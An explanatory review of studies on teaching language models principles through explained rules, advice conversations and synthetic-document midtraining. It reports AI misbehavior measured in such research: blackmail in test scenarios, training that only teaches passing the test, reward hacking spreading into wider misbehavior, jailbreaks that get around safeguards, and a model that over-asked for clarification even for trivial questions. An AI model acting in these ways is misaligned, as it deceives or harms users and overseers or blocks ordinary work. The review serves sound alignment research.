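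Training on just 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation worked equally well. In these conversations, a user asks Claude for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. They look quite unlike the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude takes no action. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. Training on test-like scenarios had not improved results on such checks, which suggests that it mostly taught the model to pass the test.

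*Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Training on blocked and successful jailbreaks generalized poorly to new ones, so the researchers switched to a version of the method from *Teaching Claude Why*.

### Whether the reasons did the work

The advice conversations went through several rounds of editing. In one step, Claude reviewed each finished conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. Without this step, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the original answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

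Rewriting an answer can change its advice, tone and level of detail, as well as the reasons it gives. The experiment therefore shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but it doesn't identify which of these changes matters. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and delete only the reasons.

Another possible explanation is that the training changed what the model expects an AI to be like. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations, Claude may fall back on the AI characters in its original training data, many of which come from science fiction. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team then trained models on about 12,000 stories about AIs that behave well, many of them set in ordinary difficult conversations. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution cut misbehavior by a further factor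 of 1.3 to 3, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The stories also give the characters' reasons, so the two explanations are hard to separate, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to know which parts are necessary.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) provides some evidence that training documents can work without explaining a rule. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that portrayed concern for animals as a normal part of good decision-making. They included no moral instructions and avoided explicit ethical arguments. This model scored 77% on a test of compassion toward animals, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content.

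That comparison favors the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The language model that wrote them also graded the test. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that explanations account for every gain from documents.

Models may also need little explanation for rules that match what they have already learned, as Bai and colleagues' results suggested. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model partly followed rules about honesty and avoiding harm before any training on them, which made the effect of the training harder to see. The paper therefore also used arbitrary rules, including one about which cheeses to prefer. An unusual company policy would likewise be a better test of whether a model can learn from a reason.

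### Later training and other models

In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study, the advantage of training on documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. In contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training a small Claude model on documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness, which would tend to preserve the effect, and training on code or customer service might not preserve it.

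OpenAI had reported a mostly negative result two months before the Anthropic studies. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers took three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason about math and code, with no safety training.

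On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic chat tests, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. The three copies' average scores on tests of AI agents did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

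Unlike Li and colleagues, OpenAI used documents that told stories about AIs instead of explaining a spec, and did not follow them with examples of good behavior. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone were not enough. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the different results, because OpenAI used 340 million tokens, more than eight times as many as Li and colleagues.

In OpenAI's results, the copies with good and bad examples clearly differed on only two chat tests. One was a blackmail test, where the good examples did help. Both Anthropic studies relied heavily on tests of that kind. If documents affect blackmail scenarios more than other behavior, those studies may overstate how far the benefits extend.

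The closest thing to a replication is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which followed Li and colleagues' approach with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than theirs. The researchers tested the model in four settings that differed from its training. In one, it played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to get it to endorse a delusion. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved results on every safety test. Midtraining on documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations.

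Google DeepMind also had trouble with over-inclusion. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the team generated conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was reasonable, but almost all of them showed cases where asking was appropriate, so the model didn't learn when not to ask. It asked for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?" The document that eventually worked best explained how to weigh traits against one another and when not to follow them. The team didn't compare it with a version that lacked the explanations, so it can't say how much they contributed.

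Models could also describe a principle more easily than they could act on it. Google DeepMind's first midtrained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a similar gap when a model answered differently depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

Explanations also don't make up for a faulty reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the wider misbehavior that can follow when it learns to reward hack. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards.

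### Tokens are not hours of work

None of these studies measures how much human work an explanation saves. Kutasov and colleagues replaced 85 million tokens with 3 million, but models wrote and filtered the text, so this mostly saved computing. If people had to check all the text, the smaller set would cut their reading time from 4,250 hours to 150, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

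People still have to write the principles. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Model Spec, and many others have reviewed it. Testing and fixing a training method also takes time. Google DeepMind's team spent many staff weeks on midtraining before getting positive results, though much of that work would not need repeating for the next set of principles.

The studies also compare principles with demonstrations written by models rather than with human labels. In four weeks of full-time work, one person could judge about 4,800 chatbot answers at two minutes each and write down a reason for some of them. None of the studies trained a model on such judgments to see whether it would behave as well as one trained on an explained rule.
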